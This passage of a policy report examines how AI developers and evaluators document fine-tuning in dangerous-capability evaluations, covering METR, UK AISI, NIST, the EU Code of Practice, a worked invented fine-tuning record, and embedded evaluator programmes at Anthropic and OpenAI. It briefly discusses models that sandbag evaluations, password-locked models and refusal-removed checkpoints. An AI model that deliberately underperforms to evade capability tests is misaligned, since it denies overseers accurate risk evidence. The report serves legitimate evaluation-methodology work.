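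Independent results could partly compensate for missing details, but they are rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a difference comes from the prompts, the sampling, chance or a different version of the model.

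## Guidance from evaluators and the EU Code of Practice

STREAM sets out what a developer should publish after a test. Evaluators and government institutes have also written guidance on how to run a test and what to record during it, and the European Union has a code of practice on what developers should report to its regulator. Most of this guidance concerns prompts, tools and sampling settings. METR's document is unusual among the evaluators' in telling readers to fine-tune the model routinely.

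### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR (2024) wrote its guidelines mainly for tests of how well AI agents complete long tasks on their own. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it.

The evaluator starts with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. It then runs the model on a development set and sorts the failures. METR calls a failure spurious if a little training data, better software or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. Refusals are spurious, and so is submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of the token budget left. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR also has a category for tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on some tasks may do harm on others. For example, an agent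 may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

The evaluator has to deal with every spurious failure and make a good-faith effort to train away the real ones. It can stop once it has addressed all the major causes of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. This is one of the few published criteria for when an evaluator has tried hard enough, and a report could state in one sentence whether the team met it.

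On the final test set, the evaluator still corrects spurious failures but not real ones. Suppose a fine-tuned agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and fails another 15 because it refuses. The evaluator can train the model further and rerun those 15 tasks, or count them as successes and report 55. Counting them may overstate the model's capability, since it might have failed some of those tasks anyway, but a developer who applied this rule could not gain from having trained its model badly.

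METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so under this rule OpenAI would have had to fix at least some of the cybersecurity runs in its gpt-oss study in which the model gave up too early, or count them as successes. This might have changed the study's results.

METR also tells evaluators with several fine-tuned versions to use the best one. They can run them all and pick the highest scorer, or run a few and explain why those should do best. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the team may have overfitted, and METR suggests also testing a version less closely fitted to the development set. Evaluators can check the whole procedure on a password-locked model, though METR does not require it. The final score should be the same as it would be without the locking.

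The final report should explain why the agent failed on each test run that fell short of the best score, and list any warning signs. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR doesn't expect them to rule out a large gain that another team might find after trying 100 strategies. Ideally, another team later tests the declaration by trying to beat the score.

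These declarations address effort more directly than anything in STREAM or the conference checklists, but the guidelines do not call for the evidence behind them. The list of report contents has no entry for the number of fine-tuned versions, their scores, the training data, the settings or the compute. METR suggests having an outside reviewer read the test-run transcripts, which would show why the chosen model failed but not which other models the team had trained and rejected.

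METR described the collection containing these guidelines as a beta and an early working draft, version 0.1. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

In 2025, UK AISI standardised how its own teams run elicitation experiments and summarised the result in the structured protocol mentioned earlier, which is a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study. They guard against data leakage and account for differences between training and test data. They also report both positive and negative results in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

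All of this would suit a fine-tuning study. A baseline is especially important, because a team that changes the prompt and trains the model at the same time can't tell which change raised the score. But the techniques the institute names in its summary are prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, agent software and groups of cooperating models. The summary doesn't name fine-tuning, although the institute's own researchers fine-tuned protein models in the filtering study.

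The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who skips an effective technique may therefore get results similar to those of a considerably smaller model. The institute shares its negative results internally, so they help its own researchers more than outside readers.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

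The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The announcement does not mention fine-tuning.

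NIST took comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which important practices were missing. Other institutes were still citing the initial draft in July. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test, including uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a separate draft that opened for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. In uplift studies, the participants' skill matters as well as the model's training.

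### The Network's three-way split

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first guidance document on 23 July, after a meeting in Seoul.

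*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. For tests of AI agents, it refers readers to other sources, including METR's 2024 protocol and further advice METR published in 2025.

The Network describes tuning a test on the same items that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, evaluators divide the items into three sets:

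1. They set aside a handful of exploratory items, typically two to five. They try out prompts on these by hand and read the answers, which soon reveals whether the model has misunderstood the task.
2. They put 70–80% of the items in a tuning set and use it to compare prompts, parameters and other choices. For each iteration they record what they changed, why, and how the results responded.
3. They keep the remaining 20–30% as an evaluation set, which they don't look at during tuning. Once they have fixed the configuration, they run it on this set and report the score.

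No item may belong to more than one set. If the benchmark isn't already divided, the evaluators explain how they allocated the items. They also list the settings they tried and discarded, with the reasons for the final choice, so that others can judge whether the test was fair to the model. The Network also advises keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final.

The list of discarded settings is close to what readers of a fine-tuning study need. The Network asks evaluators to record the configurations and the effect of each change, not only the number of configurations, but it doesn't say how much they should publish.

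However, the settings it discusses are prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, the company serving the model, and safeguards. It gives no advice on learning rates, training seeds or sources of training examples. This is understandable, because outside evaluators often cannot access a model's weights.

### Applying the split when the weights change

Choosing between prompts passes little information from the tuning set to the final configuration. If a team compares 16 prompts and keeps one, its choice carries at most 4 bits. But fine-tuning can store the answers themselves in the weights. Every run that has memorised its training items will score close to 100% on them, so those items can't show which run is best.

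A team that fine-tunes therefore has to divide the tuning set again, into items for training the model and items for choosing between runs. For a benchmark of 200 items, the Network's proportions might give 5 exploratory items, 145 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. The team could train on 100 of the 145, use the other 45 to choose between runs, and leave the 50 evaluation items untouched.

The final score now rests on a quarter of the benchmark. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* items, the standard error of its score is approximately:

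$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 40%, this is 3.5 percentage points with 200 items and 6.9 with 50. A quarter of the items means twice the error. The table gives 95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method, a standard calculation for percentages, for three ways of using the 200 items:

| Use of the 200 items | Exploratory | Training | Selection or tuning | Final test | Interval for a score of 40% |
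|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 33–47% |
| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own items | 5 | 100 | 45 | 50 | 28–54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples from elsewhere | 5 | 0 | 45 | 150 | 33–48% |

A team that only tuned prompts and put all 145 items in the tuning set would also report a score on 50 items, so it would have the same 28–54% interval.

The loss of precision can change a safety conclusion. Suppose the level of concern is 50%. A score of 40% is clearly below that level with 200 test items, but not with 50, because the interval then includes 50%. With 50 items, the model's score is clearly below the level only if it solves at most 18 (36%), compared with at most 86 of 200 (43%).

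Evaluators should still split the benchmark. Without the split, they would have a precise score for a model that either may have memorized the answers or was never fine-tuned. But a report that gives only the size of the whole benchmark will make its result look twice as precise as it is.

The most practical remedy is usually to take training examples from another source and keep the benchmark for selection and testing. This almost restores the original precision. The examples still have to resemble the test closely enough to bring out the ability, and Oak, the sandbagging model in the auditing game, shows what can happen when they don't. In a footnote that supports departing from the standard percentages, the Network calls them a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets matters more.

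Evaluators could also divide the 200 items into four groups of 50 and train four models, each on three of the groups, then test each model on the group it had not seen. Every item would count once towards the final score, which would bring the interval back to roughly 33–47% but take about four times the compute. That is affordable at $50 a run, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, but may not be for reinforcement learning on a very large model. The result would describe the training method rather than any single model, and the team would have to choose each model's checkpoint using only that model's training groups.

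Asking each of the 50 questions many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for a small sample of questions. If a model always solves 20 of the questions and never solves the other 30, ten attempts at each will give the same 40% score as one attempt.

Scores on the selection set are also imprecise. With 45 items, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the team may well pick a run that isn't the best one it trained. This may lower the final score, which matters to an evaluator looking for the worst case. Publishing the selection score of every run lets readers see how close the choice was.

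Random allocation can also put related questions in both the training and test sets. For example, if a benchmark has four questions about each of 50 laboratory protocols, a random split will put questions about the same protocol in both sets. The model can then learn about a protocol from a training question and use that knowledge to answer a test question. Evaluators who fine-tune should keep all questions about a protocol in the same set and report that they did.

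### Preregistration

The Network describes preregistration as best practice. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. Reuel and colleagues, however, found no preregistration for any benchmark they examined.

A plan for a fine-tuning study can set the range of settings, the minimum number of runs, the rule for choosing between runs and the score that would cause concern. It can't list every run, because good settings depend on earlier results.

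A plan can also commit a team to too little work. A developer that preregisters three runs and completes all three has followed its plan but may still have missed the dangerous ability. A better plan would include a stopping condition, such as training until ten further configurations bring no improvement.

The Network's definition includes review and approval but doesn't require anyone outside the organisation to see the plan, so OpenAI's internally preregistered thresholds may well satisfy it. An outside body could address this by holding a dated copy of the plan, even if the thresholds stayed confidential.

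### Canada's note on what to share

ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of the Network. The document covers reporting in general, not only automated tests. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpreting the result, and any conflicts of interest. The last item applies to any developer that fine-tunes and tests its own model.

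The note recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. Like the intervals in the gpt-oss study, these don't cover variation between training runs.

ISED doesn't discuss fine-tuning, but its advice on sensitive material also applies to it. It allows evaluators to give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the model's developer. When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, evaluators should still explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps provide harmless synthetic examples. That would be a reasonable way to describe the altered laboratory protocols in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

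The note also recommends withholding a large part of each benchmark, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training data. Publishing the training set from a fine-tuning study can also contaminate later models. A model that had already learned from those examples would look more capable before fine-tuning and would appear to gain less from it.

ISED wants detail to be proportionate to the risk and reporting templates to remain flexible, because rigid rules may encourage gaming. But this flexibility means an evaluator could follow every heading in the note and fully describe a fine-tuned model's version, prompts and temperature without explaining how it was trained.

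### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them, and developers who don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, whose final version dates from July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

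Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and that the method is free of faults. The Code's examples of how to demonstrate it include using adequate sample sizes, keeping test data out of training, and repeating an evaluation under different conditions. External validity means that the results are a sound guide to what the model does outside the test. A developer might support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

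The Code defines reproducibility much as the National Academies do. Developers may demonstrate it by having an independent team successfully repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these models) enough of the data, code and documentation, including the elicitation techniques. For a fine-tuned model, that should logically include the training data and settings. But the Code gives both options as examples of acceptable evidence, not as a list of required fields, and it never mentions seeds, hyperparameters or discarded runs.

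The requirement on elicitation is stronger. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The Code lists fine-tuning as one such technique, along with prompts, tools and more computation at test time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares this requirement with the practices of eight AI companies, also gives fine-tuning as an example of an elicitation technique.

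The Code names fine-tuning only as an example, so it isn't compulsory, but developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Anyone can train an open-weight model, so its developer probably couldn't meet this minimum without fine-tuning it. For a closed model, the need for fine-tuning depends on whether the scenario includes stolen weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune. The Code also mentions fine-tuning attacks as a way to test safeguards.

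Evaluation teams are entitled to adequate compute, including for repeated runs, and to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and independent outside evaluators should get adequate time by the same standard. SecureBio had fewer than 20 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What reaches the AI Office and what reaches the public

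A developer sends the AI Office a Model Report for each model it places on the EU market. Much less has to be public:

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | A description of how the developer elicited the model | No specific requirement |
| Results | All results relevant to understanding the risks | A high-level description |
| Inputs and outputs | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | No specific requirement |
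| Detailed account of evaluations | On request, for at least 10 years | No specific requirement |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards or are commercially sensitive |

The Code requires even the public summary only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A developer could therefore comply without telling the public anything about its fine-tuning.

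The AI Office is in a much better position, but how much it learns depends on how it interprets "how the model was elicited", because one sentence about custom fine-tuning and a full training log both describe this. The five samples come from the test, not the training data, and are a weak check even on the test. If one output in ten has a serious fault, five random samples will include no faulty outputs 59% of the time.

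The timing can also limit scrutiny. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days later. Until then, an interim report gives the developer's reasons for proceeding, but it doesn't have to include the section on evaluations and elicitation. Anyone could therefore download an open-weight model up to three weeks before the regulator learns how the developer fine-tuned it.

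Developers have to update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Better evaluation methods can be grounds for an update, so a stronger fine-tuning attack published by outsiders might require a developer to revisit an old result. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months in any case.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was to begin a year later. The Commission's powers include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them. The AI Office could therefore request the number of training runs, the selection rule and the total compute, even though the Code doesn't list them.

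In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a rule on such records, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's and appear to have removed that rule.

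## What the cases share, where they differ, and a complete fine-tuning record

The table shows how much of the fine-tuning record each requirement or study covers. "Yes" means it covers most of what a reader would need. "Partly" means it covers some of that, or gives enough information to work some of it out.

| | Kind | Data provenance | Hyperparameters | Seeds | Selection procedure | Compute spent |
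|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Requirement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| STREAM | Requirement | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| METR's elicitation guidelines | Requirement | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| The Network's *Best Practice* | Requirement | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Requirement | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Password-locked models | Study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
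| Re-tests of RepNoise and TAR | Study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| TamperBench | Study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Study | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Protein models | Study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| gpt-oss, biology | Study | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss, cybersecurity | Study | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

Six of the seven studies describe their training data well, but only two fully explain how the researchers chose the run they reported. Few state how many runs the researchers tried.

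STREAM, METR's guidelines, the Network's document and the EU Code all concern evaluations of AI models, but none fully covers any of the five groups. The NeurIPS checklist fully covers three, though it applies to machine-learning papers of every kind. This is partly because the evaluation documents deal mostly with prompts and tools. The EU's AI Office can also request details that the Code does not list.

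A "yes" means that a study disclosed the item, not that its evidence is strong. The protein study gets a "yes" for seeds because Maiwald and colleagues reported training each model with a single seed.

### Three purposes

Much of the difference comes from what each group wanted to find out. Researchers who compare training methods want other people to adopt the better one, so they have little reason to withhold the recipe, and publishing it is often the point of the paper. The usual danger is an exaggerated gain, and running several seeds and reporting the search honestly protect against that fairly well.

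Researchers who test a defence are claiming that it withstands every attack within some range, and one successful run refutes that claim. The range of attacks and the number of attempts therefore matter more than the average result. Readers also need access to the defended model so they can attack it themselves. Qi and colleagues could correct the results for RepNoise and TAR because the developers of both defences had released their models.

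A developer deciding whether to release a model has to show that it put as much effort into fine-tuning as an attacker would. This claim is the hardest to check, and outsiders have the least information for checking it. The developer benefits from a low score, works to a deadline, and may hold hazardous data and trade secrets. Outsiders can't repeat the training on a closed model without the developer's help. Anyone can repeat it once the weights are open, but by then the release can't be reversed.

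### A complete record for an invented evaluation

The record below combines the fields from the earlier cases. The right-hand column describes a developer fine-tuning an open-weight model to see how well it can find errors in laboratory protocols. The developer, model and evaluation are all fictional.

| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The danger, the assumed attacker and the level of concern, with the date the team set them | Help with dangerous laboratory work; a professional team with $500,000; 60%, set before training |
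| Starting model | Checkpoint, active safeguards and score before fine-tuning | 30 billion parameters; final checkpoint with refusals removed; 38% |
| Source of examples | Authors, time per example and the authors' own score on the task | 20 biologists; one hour each; 64% |
| Amount of data | Distinct examples, tokens and passes | 2,000 demonstrations; 5.4 million tokens, including the protocols; 10 passes |
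| Filtering and overlap | Candidates, rule for keeping them and comparison with the test | 2,300 candidates; a second biologist rejected 300; no protocol appears in both training and test |
| Test split | Items for choosing between runs and items for the final score | 150 and 300 questions, with all questions about a protocol in the same set |
| Hyperparameters | Final values, range tried and settings that stayed fixed | 24 configurations: four learning rates, three batch sizes and two warm-up lengths |
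| Seeds | Number for each configuration, and proof that they changed the run | 3 in the search; 5 new ones for the final configuration; logs show different data orders |
| Selection rule | The rule and the data it used | Highest average over 3 seeds on the 150 questions |
| All runs | Number and scores, including failures | 72 search runs, best score 61%; pilot runs, of which two crashed |
| Final result | Every held-out score, the mean and the spread | 49, 52, 53, 57 and 59%; mean 54%, standard deviation 4 points |
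| Compute | The reported run and the total | 8 GPU-hours a run; 716 in total |
| Reason for stopping | Whether scores were still rising, and why the search ended | Flat after the eighth pass; the team had tried every planned configuration |
| Outside review | Who saw which details, and when | One evaluator, after the final runs, with all logs and 50 demonstrations |

The total compute comes from three stages:

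| Stage | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs | | 100 |
| Search | 24 configurations × 3 seeds × 8 | 576 |
| Final runs | 5 seeds × 8 | 40 |
| Total | | 716 |

A reader can check part of this record without the logs. Ten passes over 5.4 million tokens make 54 million tokens. By the formula used for the biology studies, training a 30-billion-parameter model on them takes about 9.7 exaFLOPs, or roughly 8 hours on one H100 at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assumed. If the developer had reported 2 hours or 30 hours, one of the entries would be wrong.

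The 95% interval for the mean of the five final runs is

$$54 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 54 \pm 5$$

or about 49–59%. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. This interval covers variation between training runs on these particular questions. A different set of 300 questions might also give a different score, and that source of error alone would produce an interval of about 48–60%. The record should state which kind of variation an interval covers.

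### What "61% after fine-tuning" would hide

Suppose the developer published only the 61% score and the 8 GPU-hours used in the run that achieved it. Readers would probably conclude that the model had exceeded the 60% level of concern, that anyone repeating the training would get about the same score, and that doing so would cost about $32 at $4 per GPU-hour.

The complete record does not support the published score of 61%. None of the five new runs reached 60% on the held-out questions, and their average was 7 points below the published score. The 61% was the highest of 72 scores on the questions used to choose between runs. Luck alone could explain it, because if all 72 models had been equally good, with scores averaging 54% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would still have scored about 63% or 64% on average.

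The cost is also too low for anyone starting without the recipe. The whole project used 716 GPU-hours, about 90 times as many as the winning run, and would cost $2,864. The data would cost much more. If the biologists earned $100 an hour, the 2,000 demonstrations would cost $200,000, not counting the rejected ones.

However, a developer who published only the 54% would mislead readers in the other direction. If the spread between final runs reflects real differences between models, and scores are roughly normally distributed, about one run in 15 would exceed 60%. An attacker who had the data and the final settings could train 15 models for $480 and keep the best. The model is close to the level of concern, and readers who saw only the 61% or only the 54% would not learn this.

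The "one in 15" estimate is itself uncertain because it rests on only five runs. The 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.4 to 11.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one run in 160 to nearly one in three. Another 20 final runs would narrow this range considerably and cost $640, which seems cheap for a decision the developer can't reverse. But readers can only ask for more runs if they know there were five.

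### Arguments for withholding and for publishing

The strongest reason to withhold part of such a record is that an attacker could misuse it. In the invented case, obtaining the demonstrations would save an attacker $200,000 and months of recruiting biologists, while obtaining only the final settings would save at most the $2,832 the developer spent on everything except the winning run. The settings matter more where good data is already public, as it is for protein models, but the whole attack in that case cost less than $80.

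Developers also have trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions commercially sensitive material such as compute and training information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that competitors could copy a developer's data preparation methods if the developer described them in full.

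Compute figures can reveal a further secret. If a developer of a closed model publishes the operations *C* and the tokens *D* for a fine-tuning run, anyone can estimate the number of parameters:

$$P \approx \frac{C}{6D}$$

If a report gives GPU-hours instead of operations, the estimate is rougher but still informative. Developers of closed models often keep this number private. They could instead publish the number of runs and the ratio of total compute to the compute of one run, which is about 90 in the example. An open-weight developer doesn't have this excuse, because its model's size is already public.

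The remaining objection is that preparing and protecting confidential material takes staff time, and a long review can delay a release. This applies more to writing up every experiment in detail than to publishing counts from the logs.

But publication lets other people find mistakes. The developers of TAR did not know that a software component was overriding their seeds until outsiders re-tested the model. Publication also makes results comparable. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering biology data from a model's original training worked in some studies but not in gpt-oss. Different filtering methods may explain this, but it is hard to tell because model cards often omit how much data the developers removed and how much compute they used to filter it.

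Lasting access to the same model also makes results easier to trust, because outsiders can repeat the tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that this prevents developers from selecting only their best runs. In a safety evaluation, developers may instead be tempted to report a weak run, and repeating the tests addresses that too.

Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where she considers the science nascent and the methods unsettled, so an auditor has no accepted standard to check a company against. Nobody has established how much effort is enough in fine-tuning either, so other developers learn very little from an evaluator's private verdict that one developer tried hard enough.

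These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the reasons for secrecy apply mainly to training examples, working configurations and code, while most of the benefits of publication come from counts, ranges and scores.

### Which fields can be public

In the table, "confidential" means the developer shows the information to an outside evaluator but not to the public. "Either" means the choice depends on the model or the danger.

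| Field | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, assumed attacker and level of concern | Public | Readers can't interpret the score without them, and they contain no training method |
| Starting checkpoint, safeguards and original score | Public | They show how far fine-tuning moved the model |
| Authors, amount and filtering of the data | Public | A description is far less useful to an attacker than the examples |
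| Training examples | Confidential | They are the costliest part of an attack to replace; harmless samples can be public |
| Test questions | Confidential | Publication could let later models train on them |
| Range of hyperparameters | Public | It shows how widely the team searched without revealing what worked |
| Final hyperparameters | Either | Public for a failed or harmless run; confidential if they complete a working attack |
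| Number of seeds and every score | Public | Attackers gain little from them, and readers need them to judge chance |
| Seed values and data order | Either | They help only someone who has the same data and code |
| Selection rule and number of discarded runs | Public | They show whether choosing the best run inflated the score |
| Settings of each discarded run | Confidential | Together, they may show an attacker where to search |
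| Total compute | Either | Public for open weights; for a closed model, the ratio to one run may be enough |
| Reason for stopping | Public | It is the most direct evidence of whether more effort would have helped |
| Code and full logs | Either | Public when the danger is low; otherwise an evaluator can check the published counts against them |

Publishing the level of concern would go beyond what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a developer keeps its threshold confidential, an outside evaluator who has seen it can at least state publicly whether the score crossed it.

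If an evaluator redacted only "final hyperparameters" from this list, readers of the invented report would still know about the 72 runs, the five final scores and the 716 GPU-hours. They could tell that the result was borderline without learning how to reproduce it.

### Access for outside evaluators

The confidential fields are useful only if an evaluator can do something with them. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models, and from these built a classification of what developers can give outside evaluators. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combines them into three access levels:

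| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompting, including versions without refusals, earlier checkpoints and the model's written reasoning | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities of output tokens | Also full access to internal activations, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function |
| Information about internal tests | Statements about the runs, including conflicting results and elicitation techniques | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full internal reports and transcripts |
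| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A loss function is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. An evaluator who can choose the loss function can try training methods other than imitating examples.

Custom fine-tuning belongs to AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider clearly feasible for leading companies. They note that OpenAI let an outside party fine-tune a model on its own data in 2023. Developers can offer fine-tuning through an interface that keeps the weights on their servers. The main risk is that the evaluator's dataset, or a method the evaluator finds for bypassing safeguards, might leak.

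They also match the levels to the EU Code's terms for appropriate access, which are "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The Code doesn't define that access, so the match is their interpretation. They based it on public information, which may differ from what companies provide in private.

AL2 has an advantage over reading the developer's records for judging effort, because an evaluator who can fine-tune the model can try to beat the developer's score. In the invented case, repeating the whole project would take 716 GPU-hours, or about 11 hours on 64 GPUs. Obtaining new data would take much longer. Ten experts, each writing one demonstration an hour for eight hours a day, would need 25 working days to produce 2,000 demonstrations, which exceeds the Code's 20 days. In practice, evaluators often get less time. Charnock and colleagues mention that outside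 evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

An evaluator would therefore need the developer's training examples as well as permission to fine-tune. The classification has entries for the data behind the model itself and for internal evaluation reports, but none for the examples, seeds or discarded runs of a fine-tuning study. Full internal reports might include them, but those are available only at AL3. A developer could provide everything listed under AL2, and the evaluator still couldn't tell whether the reported run was the best of 72.

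### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond these arrangements in some respects by announcing that a team from METR would have employee-like access to the company. Six METR staff moved in, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions. Anthropic presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable for decisions without publishing everything behind them, because the evaluators see the information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

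METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of such a review can vary. The reviews below all depended on material the public couldn't see, though none was about fine-tuning for a capability test.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

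The outcome was different in the case with deeper access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

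METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is better than no disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

METR reached its own conclusions despite the access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

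A fine-tuning review on the same terms could easily end up with its most useful details redacted, because Anthropic calls compute and training information commercially sensitive. The simplest protection is to agree on which fields will be public before the work begins. An evaluator whose contract already permits publishing the number of runs is in a stronger position than one who has to negotiate after seeing it.

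### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI says that the assessors' access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An evaluator would need these materials to check a fine-tuning record. However, the initial assessments concentrate on safeguards and on the alignment of models during training and internal use. They don't cover how hard OpenAI tries to bring out dangerous abilities before a release.

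METR's part comes closest to elicitation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with access to checkpoint samples and training records. Within the agreed limits, it can set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the company's alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will report its requests and any refusals. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

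The rule on internal models would be a serious obstacle for a fine-tuning study. OpenAI never released the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous. If a similar rule applied to such versions, an evaluator could examine them thoroughly and publish nothing about their scores.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

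Because of that last rule, written records matter even to someone working in the company's offices. An OpenAI researcher might mention over lunch that the team tried 40 configurations before choosing one. Without a log, Apollo could publish that number only with OpenAI's consent.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, and Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the programme does not fulfil the pledge.

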